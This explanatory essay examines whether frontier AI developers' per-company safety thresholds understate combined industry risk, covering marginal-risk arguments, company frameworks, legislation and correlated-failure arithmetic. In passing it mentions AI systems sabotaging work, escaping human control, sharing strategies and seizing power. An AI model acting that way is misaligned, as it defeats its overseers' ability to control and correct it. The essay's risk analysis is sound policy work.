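# Do safety thresholds set for each AI developer understate the risk from all of them together?

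## What is a per-developer safety threshold, and what does it leave out?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies and institutes develop them. Governments and researchers worry that such models could help terrorists build a biological weapon, help criminals attack critical infrastructure, or escape human control. To manage these dangers, most of the leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on the risks the developer will accept and the safeguards it will apply.

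Most frameworks centre on a threshold. The developer sets it in advance, tests its models against it, and promises to add safeguards, hold back the release or stop development if a model crosses it. A threshold is per-developer if it applies to one developer's models and ignores the risk from anyone else's. But the public is exposed to every developer's models at once, and no one can tell from the individual limits how large the combined risk may be.

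### How thresholds came into use

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its own before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the large American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. They promised to assess the risks of their models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain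 how they would stay within them, and publish the result as a framework before the next summit, in France. They would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold.

The pledge was voluntary and gave each signatory wide discretion over how to define its thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which allows thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. The text is more specific about which risk the thresholds apply to, namely the severe risk "posed by a model or system", in the singular.

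At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on thresholds, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* refers to as "shared risk thresholds". A shared threshold is a common standard, not a cap on the total risk. Even if every developer adopted the same limit, each would still apply it only to its own models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger more broadly, including "cascading, secondary, or simultaneous failures of frontier models" among the ways an intolerable risk can come about.

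Frameworks have spread quickly since Seoul. The number of companies with one more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Legislation such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also increasingly requires them, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, describes four kinds of threshold a developer can use. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A risk threshold is a stated limit on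 the probability and severity of harm. For an outcome-based threshold, the developer identifies a catastrophe it wants to prevent and tests whether its model would uniquely enable someone to cause it.

Capability thresholds are the most common, and METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the fullest account of how they differ from risk thresholds. One capability it uses as an example is giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A developer could decide that any model that can do this needs stronger protection before release. The paper's example of a risk threshold is that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage through cybercrime must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

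Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect stand-in for risk. Even if a model can explain how to acquire a weapon, whether anyone dies as a result depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, what else they need, and how well society has prepared.

Older industries do state limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". These limits apply to each flight-hour or plant, so the number of accidents a country should expect still depends on how many hours its airlines fly and how many nuclear plants it runs.

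The main argument for risk thresholds is that they address what people care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer that measures these can't satisfy the rule by guarding against a harmless ability while overlooking a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit expressed in deaths or dollars lets a developer treat cyberattacks and bioweapons consistently, and that setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

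The main argument against these thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgement. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. And if a company can release a product only when the estimated risk is below a threshold, it has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

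Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. A developer should first set a risk threshold, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on to make decisions. This seems right, but the capability threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

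Practice has not moved far in that direction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers still mostly express acceptable risk through capabilities, without tying them directly to the likelihood and severity of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks than before, but notes that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model must not be able to do and includes no probability, so one can't combine five such thresholds to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

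### Absolute and marginal risk

Even a developer that states a probability has to decide whether it measures absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a developer's systems pose. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world that already has competitors' models.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that criminals use one developer's model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack this year. That is the absolute risk. The marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose other developers offer models nearly as good, and the criminals would have carried out the same attack with one of those in three cases out of four. The marginal risk is then only 0.5 percentage points if the baseline includes those models. It is the full 2 points if the baseline is a world without capable AI, in which none of these attacks would have succeeded.

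Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure and shows how much difference a particular model makes. Koessler and colleagues also prefer it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if each developer's baseline includes its competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

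The AI researcher David Scott Krueger makes a blunter objection in the blog post *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is equally careless wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. Krueger is right about the laboratory, but marginal risk can still legitimately inform a decision about one release. It can't show that the risk already in the baseline was tolerable, and if every release raises the baseline, the absolute risk can rise substantially through small increases. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring this build-up across developers among the field's open problems.

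### Five developers at 1%

Suppose that risk can be estimated reliably and that five developers have each adopted an absolute risk threshold. Each keeps the chance that its systems cause a catastrophe at 1% a year, so an auditor would find all five within their limits. How much risk has society accepted from the five together?

The only figure anyone has written down is 1%, and it applies to each developer separately. Such a limit doesn't account for the number of developers, so a sixth could start up under the same 1% limit without breaking any rule. It also leaves out causes of failure that developers share, like a flaw in a safety technique that all five use, and the effects developers have on one another, such as when competition pushes a careful developer to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

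Risks can also add up within a single project. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rules for rocket launches, which used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The rules later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the narrower the range of risks a threshold covers, the stricter it should be. They are writing about types of accident, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Whether 1% is strict enough for one developer depends on how many others there are and how their risks combine.

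How the developers' risks combine depends partly on whether they share causes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail through one shared cause. For example, if a household runs two freezers on the same circuit, one tripped breaker thaws the contents of both. If each freezer has its own circuit, a tripped breaker thaws only one, but there are two breakers that can trip, so the household will find spoiled food on more mornings. Separate circuits are better for someone who mainly fears losing everything at once, while a single circuit is better for someone who wants as few mornings as possible with any spoiled food.

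Losing both freezers may also be more than twice as bad as losing one, because then there is nothing left for dinner. Economists call such a loss convex, meaning it more than doubles when the number of simultaneous failures doubles.

With AI developers, the shared circuit might be a training method, a safety test or a base model that several of them build on. Researchers call such reliance by many actors on the same or similarly built systems a monoculture. Its likely result is failure correlation, the degree to which one developer's failure makes another's more likely in the same period. Krueger compares the extreme case to coins that always match when tossed. Failure correlation is separate from the number of developers. Adding developers who run the same risk generally adds chances for something to go wrong. Sharing methods changes how the failures cluster, which can raise or lower the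 total, depending on which harm one counts.

One developer's model can add to the risk from another's even if the two share no flaw. Williams and colleagues describe a criminal who combines two models with different strengths and gets further than either would allow alone. They also consider several models that escape human control and exchange code or strategies. In both cases, part of the danger comes from the combination, and a developer that tests only its own model will probably miss that part.

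The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks from highly capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A model could carry this risk even if its developer were the only one in the world. System-wide risk, by contrast, is the risk of a defined harm from all developers' systems together over a stated period. A limit on that risk is a system-wide target, and regulators could derive the limits for single developers from it.

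## Do company policies and laws count the risk that other developers add?

Several of the largest developers consider competitors' models when they set their own safeguards, but mainly as a reason to relax those safeguards. None of them sets a limit on the total risk from its own models and its competitors' models. The laws of the European Union, California and New York don't set such a limit either.

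### Anthropic's plans for itself and for the industry

Anthropic addresses the problem most directly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The company dropped that language when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says that from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without them, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough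 to prepare for.

The policy covers four dangers: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, sabotage by AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended, and automated research, especially on AI itself. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

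For known weapons, Anthropic's own plan nearly matches the recommendation. The company will keep at least its current protections, including classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, and it expects these to meet the recommendation.

The gap is much wider for automated research. The recommendation is for a developer to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also be able to stop its own chief executive from getting round the rules. Anthropic's plan for itself is to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' tendencies, improve how it searches for holes in its safeguards, and report publicly on all of this. These steps are useful, but a company could complete them all and still fall well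 short of the recommended standard.

Even the recommendations apply to each developer separately, so several insignificant increases in risk could still add up to a significant one. Anthropic would like third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. These third parties would be well placed to add up the risks, but Anthropic doesn't propose that they do so.

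One of the recommended standards, the one for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), does depend on other developers. A developer should defend its weights against the strongest likely thieves outside any credible safety regime. Competitors inside the regime don't count as threats, so bringing one more developer under the rules makes security easier for all the others, an effect that a limit based on one company alone can't reflect.

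### When Anthropic points to its competitors

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. The report combines risk across Anthropic's models but not other developers'. It has to describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic promises to admit when that risk is significant, even if Anthropic's own marginal contribution is small.

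If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also give explicit approval.

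This should make it harder to use the argument casually. But Anthropic alone decides whether the industry's risk is "high", with no set number or method for deciding. There is also no level of industry-wide risk at which the answer has to be no.

The most recent report, from Anthropic, came out in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, which is more than most companies disclose. Still, "low" describes only Anthropic's models, and nobody can add it to another company's rating to get a total.

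### Three commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

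Another applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own models until it does. Finally, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

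These promises don't cover a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to a delay in this one. Yet the total risk is probably highest here, since at least two developers have very powerful models and at least one is handling its model badly. The promises also don't require a delay if Anthropic can't tell how far along or how careful its competitors are, because it would lack the evidence that triggers one.

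A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a financial filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A document dated one day earlier gives Anthropic's view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The appendix also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the promises may soon matter, but the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a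 date.

It is hard to establish whether even Anthropic has reached this point. METR studied an unredacted version of the August report and other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

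METR could at least see the data. Anthropic withheld some of it from the public because publishing it could help other developers move faster. This reason is sensible, but if every developer withholds such data, none will have the strong evidence about the others that promises like these require.

### How other developers use the comparison

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. These six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

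OpenAI's rule, introduced in April 2025, was the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

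In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this line in September, but kept a provision allowing it to adjust security levels if a model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also warned that some safeguards do much less good for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

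Microsoft considered how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

Meta built the comparison into its threshold. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models, and terrorists could use either one to build the same weapon, each company can truthfully say that the attack would have been possible without its model. Under Meta's test, neither model crosses the threshold, although the attack would have been impossible if neither had been released. Staying below the threshold becomes easier for each company as more competitors offer the same dangerous ability.

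### What a company would need to know

Developers have a reasonable argument for comparing themselves with competitors. If criminals can easily get help from an unprotected model, blocking the same request on an equally capable one may prevent very few crimes. Safeguards take money and time and irritate legitimate users. A developer might do more good by putting that effort elsewhere, and the public may be worse off if its customers leave for a less careful competitor.

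Williams and colleagues point out that a company has to establish three things before this can justify weaker safeguards. The first is that the competitor's model really has the dangerous ability. Developers struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own.

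It also has to know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't discover all of them by using the model. Two developers may also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a competitor's any better.

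Lastly, the company has to establish that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. This depends on the type of harm. For a terrorist seeking a biological weapon, for example, the total stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the competitor's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. None of these is safe to assume. The terrorist may use the best-known model, or already have an account with the more careful developer. The earlier cyberattack example, in which the marginal risk was only a quarter of the absolute risk, relied on knowing that the criminals would have switched in three cases out of four, a figure no company has in reality.

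Accidents are different, because they can happen without anyone looking for a dangerous model. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, a second chatbot with the same fault puts more people in danger. Similarly, a second model that might escape human control adds another chance of an escape, whatever the first one does.

So the comparison with competitors is most convincing for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, and least convincing for accidents and loss of control. A framework that allowed the comparison only for misuse would be much easier to defend. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could limit the comparison in this way if the company applied it strictly, but its framework doesn't explain how the company would check for an increase.

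All three judgements are also open to wishful thinking. A company under commercial pressure has reason to overestimate its competitor's abilities, underestimate its competitor's safeguards, and conclude that its own contribution is small, so its errors are unlikely to cancel out.

### How standards erode

Suppose that companies somehow make these comparisons perfectly. Williams and colleagues argue that safety standards could still erode, either suddenly or gradually.

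Sudden erosion starts when one developer abandons its safeguards. Every competitor with a clause like OpenAI's then has grounds to relax its own, and any that hesitate may lose business to those that do. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would slow the erosion, but it ties the standard to the least careful company in the market, so every other developer could end up only slightly more careful than that one.

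Risk can gradually build up even if every company stays within its own limit. Suppose that the risk of some catastrophe is 1% a year, and that each company considers it acceptable for a new model to raise the existing risk by 5%. The first release raises it to 1.05%. The next company starts from that figure and raises it to about 1.10%. After ten releases the risk is about 1.63 times what it was at the start (1.05¹⁰), and after fifteen it has more than doubled.

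If five developers each release two models a year, they make the first ten releases in one year. Each developer can report that its own two releases raised the risk by only about 10%, and nobody had to approve the combined rise of 63%. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has warned of this, calling it "risk creep".

The example assumes that nothing lowers the risk. In practice, companies retire old models and society may get better at defending itself, so the true rise could be smaller. But the risk builds up because the baseline moves, and a fixed baseline would prevent that. If the five developers had measured every release against the original 1% and kept the total risk at or below 1.05%, the first release would have used up the whole allowed increase.

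Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for one threshold, which is whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' later releases can't make it easier for a model to stay below the threshold. Those releases can still affect what Anthropic does once a model has crossed it, because the company may then argue from marginal risk.

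### Does it help if one developer holds back?

Anthropic answers such worries by arguing that a promise to stop alone would achieve little. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's policy, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones.

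Anthropic's exception for loosening its restrictions used to be much narrower. The 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it was enough that another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The 2026 rewrite went further by changing the starting point, according to Williams and Freund, two of the researchers behind the earlier brief (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and weaken them if competitors did less. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If no one knows what competitors are doing, the strong safeguards stay in place under the old policy but not under the new one.

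Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering the same transparency. They argue that if the underlying problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

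They nevertheless came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which might mean falling behind. It could keep the promise in writing and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that the old policy had given it an incentive not to admit when a model crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been so burdensome.

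Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing the rewrite as abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement in November 2026 on the risks that Anthropic is taking. The organisation that led the statement publishes the newsletter.

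I think it is better to be honest about a promise one won't keep than to make it, but that settles only how Anthropic should write its policy, not whether it should go ahead with a dangerous model. On the second question, the argument from competition has a weakness. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The developers who create those risks can avoid them, even if Anthropic may not be able to. If every leading developer reasons this way, together they accept a risk that none of them would have chosen.

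The argument also relies on an effect that is very hard to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could lower the overall risk from AI, because other companies copy its safety research and good practices. If this effect is large, staying at the frontier could be worth some added risk from Anthropic's own models; otherwise, the company is mainly one more source of danger. We can't learn the size of this effect from a Risk Report about Anthropic's models, since the benefit would show up in the behaviour of other companies. Amodei now also proposes legislation to pace the whole industry, which would make the argument less necessary.

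### What the laws require

A law can bind all developers at once, so it could avoid the problem of one company holding back alone. But according to Williams and Freund, the company frameworks were a foundation for the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and these laws still focus on individual developers.

The EU's AI Act requires each provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from that model whose harm could spread across the EU, but each provider answers only for its own models. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also focuses on each developer's own models. A signatory promises to proceed only if it finds the systemic risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, by criteria it sets itself.

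It is also unclear whether the EU's rules let a company justify weaker precautions by pointing to a competitor. The Code distinguishes security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, which govern how it behaves. Williams and colleagues find that the Code seems to permit comparison with openly available models for security, but is less clear about safety. The comparison makes sense for security because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one.

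California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't argue that its model's instructions for a weapon don't count because a competitor's model gives the same ones. The law is stricter on this point than several company frameworks.

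SB 53 doesn't limit the total risk from all developers. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office will therefore have assessments from several competitors, which is more than any of the companies has, but the law doesn't require it to combine them. It must publish combined information about safety incidents each year, but this covers only things that have already gone wrong. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers individually.

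These laws also don't make everything in a company's framework a legal duty. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations. So when Anthropic says that the risk to the whole ecosystem is what matters, it is giving its own view, which no regulator has adopted as a standard.

Liability law may come closer to addressing combined harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the others. Some courts would reject this argument and hold every owner liable, even though no single owner could have prevented the illness. Courts might likewise hold an AI developer liable if it weakened its safeguards because a competitor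 had weaker ones, especially since it would have acknowledged the danger beforehand. But courts act after the harm, and a company can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

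## How does total risk follow from the limit on each developer?

The five developers in the earlier example each have a 1% chance of a failure every year, where a failure means that a developer's systems cause whatever harm its limit covers. Five is a realistic number for the leading companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

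Without knowing how the five developers are linked, we can put the chance of at least one failure between 1% and 5%, and the chance that all five fail in the same year between zero and 1%. Where the true figures lie in those ranges depends on what the developers share.

### The limits on the total

Across 1,000 equally likely versions of next year, a 1% risk means that each of the five developers fails in ten, which makes 50 failures in all. If the developers always fail together, those failures fall in the same ten versions, so the chance of at least one failure is 1%. If no two ever fail together, the failures fall in 50 different versions, and the chance is 5%. Any other pattern of overlap gives a figure in between.

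The general rule, where P stands for probability, is:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ sum of the single probabilities

However the failures are connected, the total risk is at least the largest single developer's risk and at most the sum of all the developers' risks. If one developer runs a 3% risk and the other four run 0.5% each, the total is between 3% and 5%.

Total risk reaches the upper end only if no two developers fail together, which can happen when one criminal group needs only one model. Say there is a 5% chance that such a group gets the help it wants next year, and that it is equally likely to get it from any of the five developers. Each developer then has a 1% risk, and the total is exactly 5%. One kind of catastrophe can also become more likely as another becomes less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example that learning that misaligned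 AI is unlikely to seize power might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

The same counting limits the chance that several developers fail in the same year. With 50 failures, at most 25 versions of next year can have two or more, so the chance of two or more failures is at most 2.5%. All five developers can fail in at most ten versions, a chance of at most 1%. Both chances can also be zero.

The chance that at least two of the five developers fail is therefore highest when they always fail in pairs, as might happen if different flaws each affected two companies. If all five always failed together, the chance would be only 1%. A regulator that checked only for flaws common to the whole industry would miss flaws shared by only two companies.

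Every arrangement has 50 failures across the 1,000 versions, so the expected, or average, number of failures is always 0.05 a year.

A cautious regulator could also use the rule without knowing how the developers' failures are linked. Limiting each of the five to a 0.2% chance of failure would guarantee that the chance of at least one failure is at most 1%. This limit would be stricter than necessary if the developers tended to fail together.

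### Five independent developers

Each developer has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a failure. If failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five avoid failure is 0.99⁵, or about 95.10%. The chance of at least one failure is the remaining 4.90%.

The chance of at least one failure in a year is slightly below 5% because adding the five risks counts a year with two failures twice. The chance of exactly one failure is 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 4.80%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.098%. The chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

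Adding the individual risks therefore approximates the total well when they are small, but not when they are large. In Gan's main scenario, which is illustrative, three developers racing to build very advanced AI together run a 75% risk of catastrophe over the whole period. If they contribute equally and independently, each has about a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe, since the chance that none of them does is then 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.25. Adding the three risks would give 111%, which is impossible.

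Adding developers raises the total risk in much the same way as adding years. Ten independent developers, each with a 1% annual risk of failure, have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure in a year, the same as one developer over ten years. If the risks stay constant and the years are independent too, five developers have about a 39% chance of at least one failure over ten years, even if every developer stays within its limit.

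If the five developers are fully dependent, so that either all fail or none does, the chance of at least one failure is only 1% a year, but the chances of two or more failures and of all five failing are also 1%. The developers are presumably somewhere between independence and full dependence, because they share some methods but not all.

### Adding a shared cause

Engineers describe the middle ground with the beta-factor model, which dates from 1974. It came out of the nuclear industry, where plants often have backup pumps and power supplies that can fail together. The model splits each component's failure rate, λ, into two parts. A share β of it, or βλ, comes from causes that hit all the components at once. The rest, (1 − β)λ, comes from causes that hit each component separately.

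The model is now a standard tool, partly because IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for electronic control systems, adopted it. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023) found 20 versions. Some estimate β from records of past failures, while others rely on experts working through a checklist of defences, such as physical separation between components and differences in their design.

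Nobody has comparable failure records for frontier AI developers, so any value of β is an assumption. If β is 10%, there is a 0.1% chance each year that a shared cause makes all five developers fail, and each developer has a 0.9% chance each year of failing for its own reasons.

There are no failures in a year only if the shared cause does not occur and no developer fails from its own causes. The probability of this is 0.999 × 0.991⁵, or about 0.955, so the chance of at least one failure is 4.5%. The chance of two or more is about 0.18%, of which 0.1 percentage points come from the shared cause and about 0.08 points from separate failures in the same year. The chance that all five developers fail is about 0.1%, almost entirely from the shared cause.

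| | Independent | β = 10% | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 4.90% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Two or more fail | 0.098% | 0.18% | 1% |
| All five fail | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.05 | about 0.05 | 0.05 |

A modest shared cause barely changes the chance of at least one failure, but it nearly doubles the chance of two or more and makes the failure of all five about ten million times as likely. Even with β at 50%, the chance of at least one failure is about 3%. A regulator can therefore estimate that chance fairly well without knowing β, but it can say almost nothing useful about the chance of the whole industry failing at once until it knows β.

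The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits every component. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the original version works well for two components but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with more backups. Later versions, such as the Multiple Greek Letter method, add parameters for causes that hit only some components. For AI, a flaw in one base model might affect the two developers that build on it but not the other three. In that case, the 0.1% chance that all five fail is probably too high for a β of 10%, but the chance that two or more fail isn't necessarily too high. Lenders use a smoother model, in which every borrower depends to some degree on the state of the economy.

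All these calculations also assume the 1% figure is correct. If all five developers measured their risk with the same faulty test, all five figures could be too low.

### Is one failure enough?

If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the first row of the table applies. Correlation between failures lowers the risk, from 4.90% when developers are independent to 1% when they are fully dependent. Each developer's risk is fixed, so when more failures fall in the same years, fewer years have a catastrophe. The number of developers is the problem in this case, because each additional independent developer adds almost one percentage point to the total risk.

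If society can absorb one failure but not several, correlation between developers' failures raises the risk. The chance of two or more failures rises from 0.098% when failures are independent to 1% when they are fully dependent. The number of developers also matters, because two are more likely to fail by chance when there are more of them, but correlation matters much more.

Many harms lie between these extremes, with each additional failure doing more damage than the last. A simple way to represent this is to square the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of damage, two do 4 and five do 25. With independent developers, the expected damage is 0.052 units a year, nearly all of it from years with a single failure. With β at 10%, it rises to 0.072. With full dependence, there is a 1% chance of 25 units of damage, so the expected damage is 0.25, almost five times the independent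 figure.

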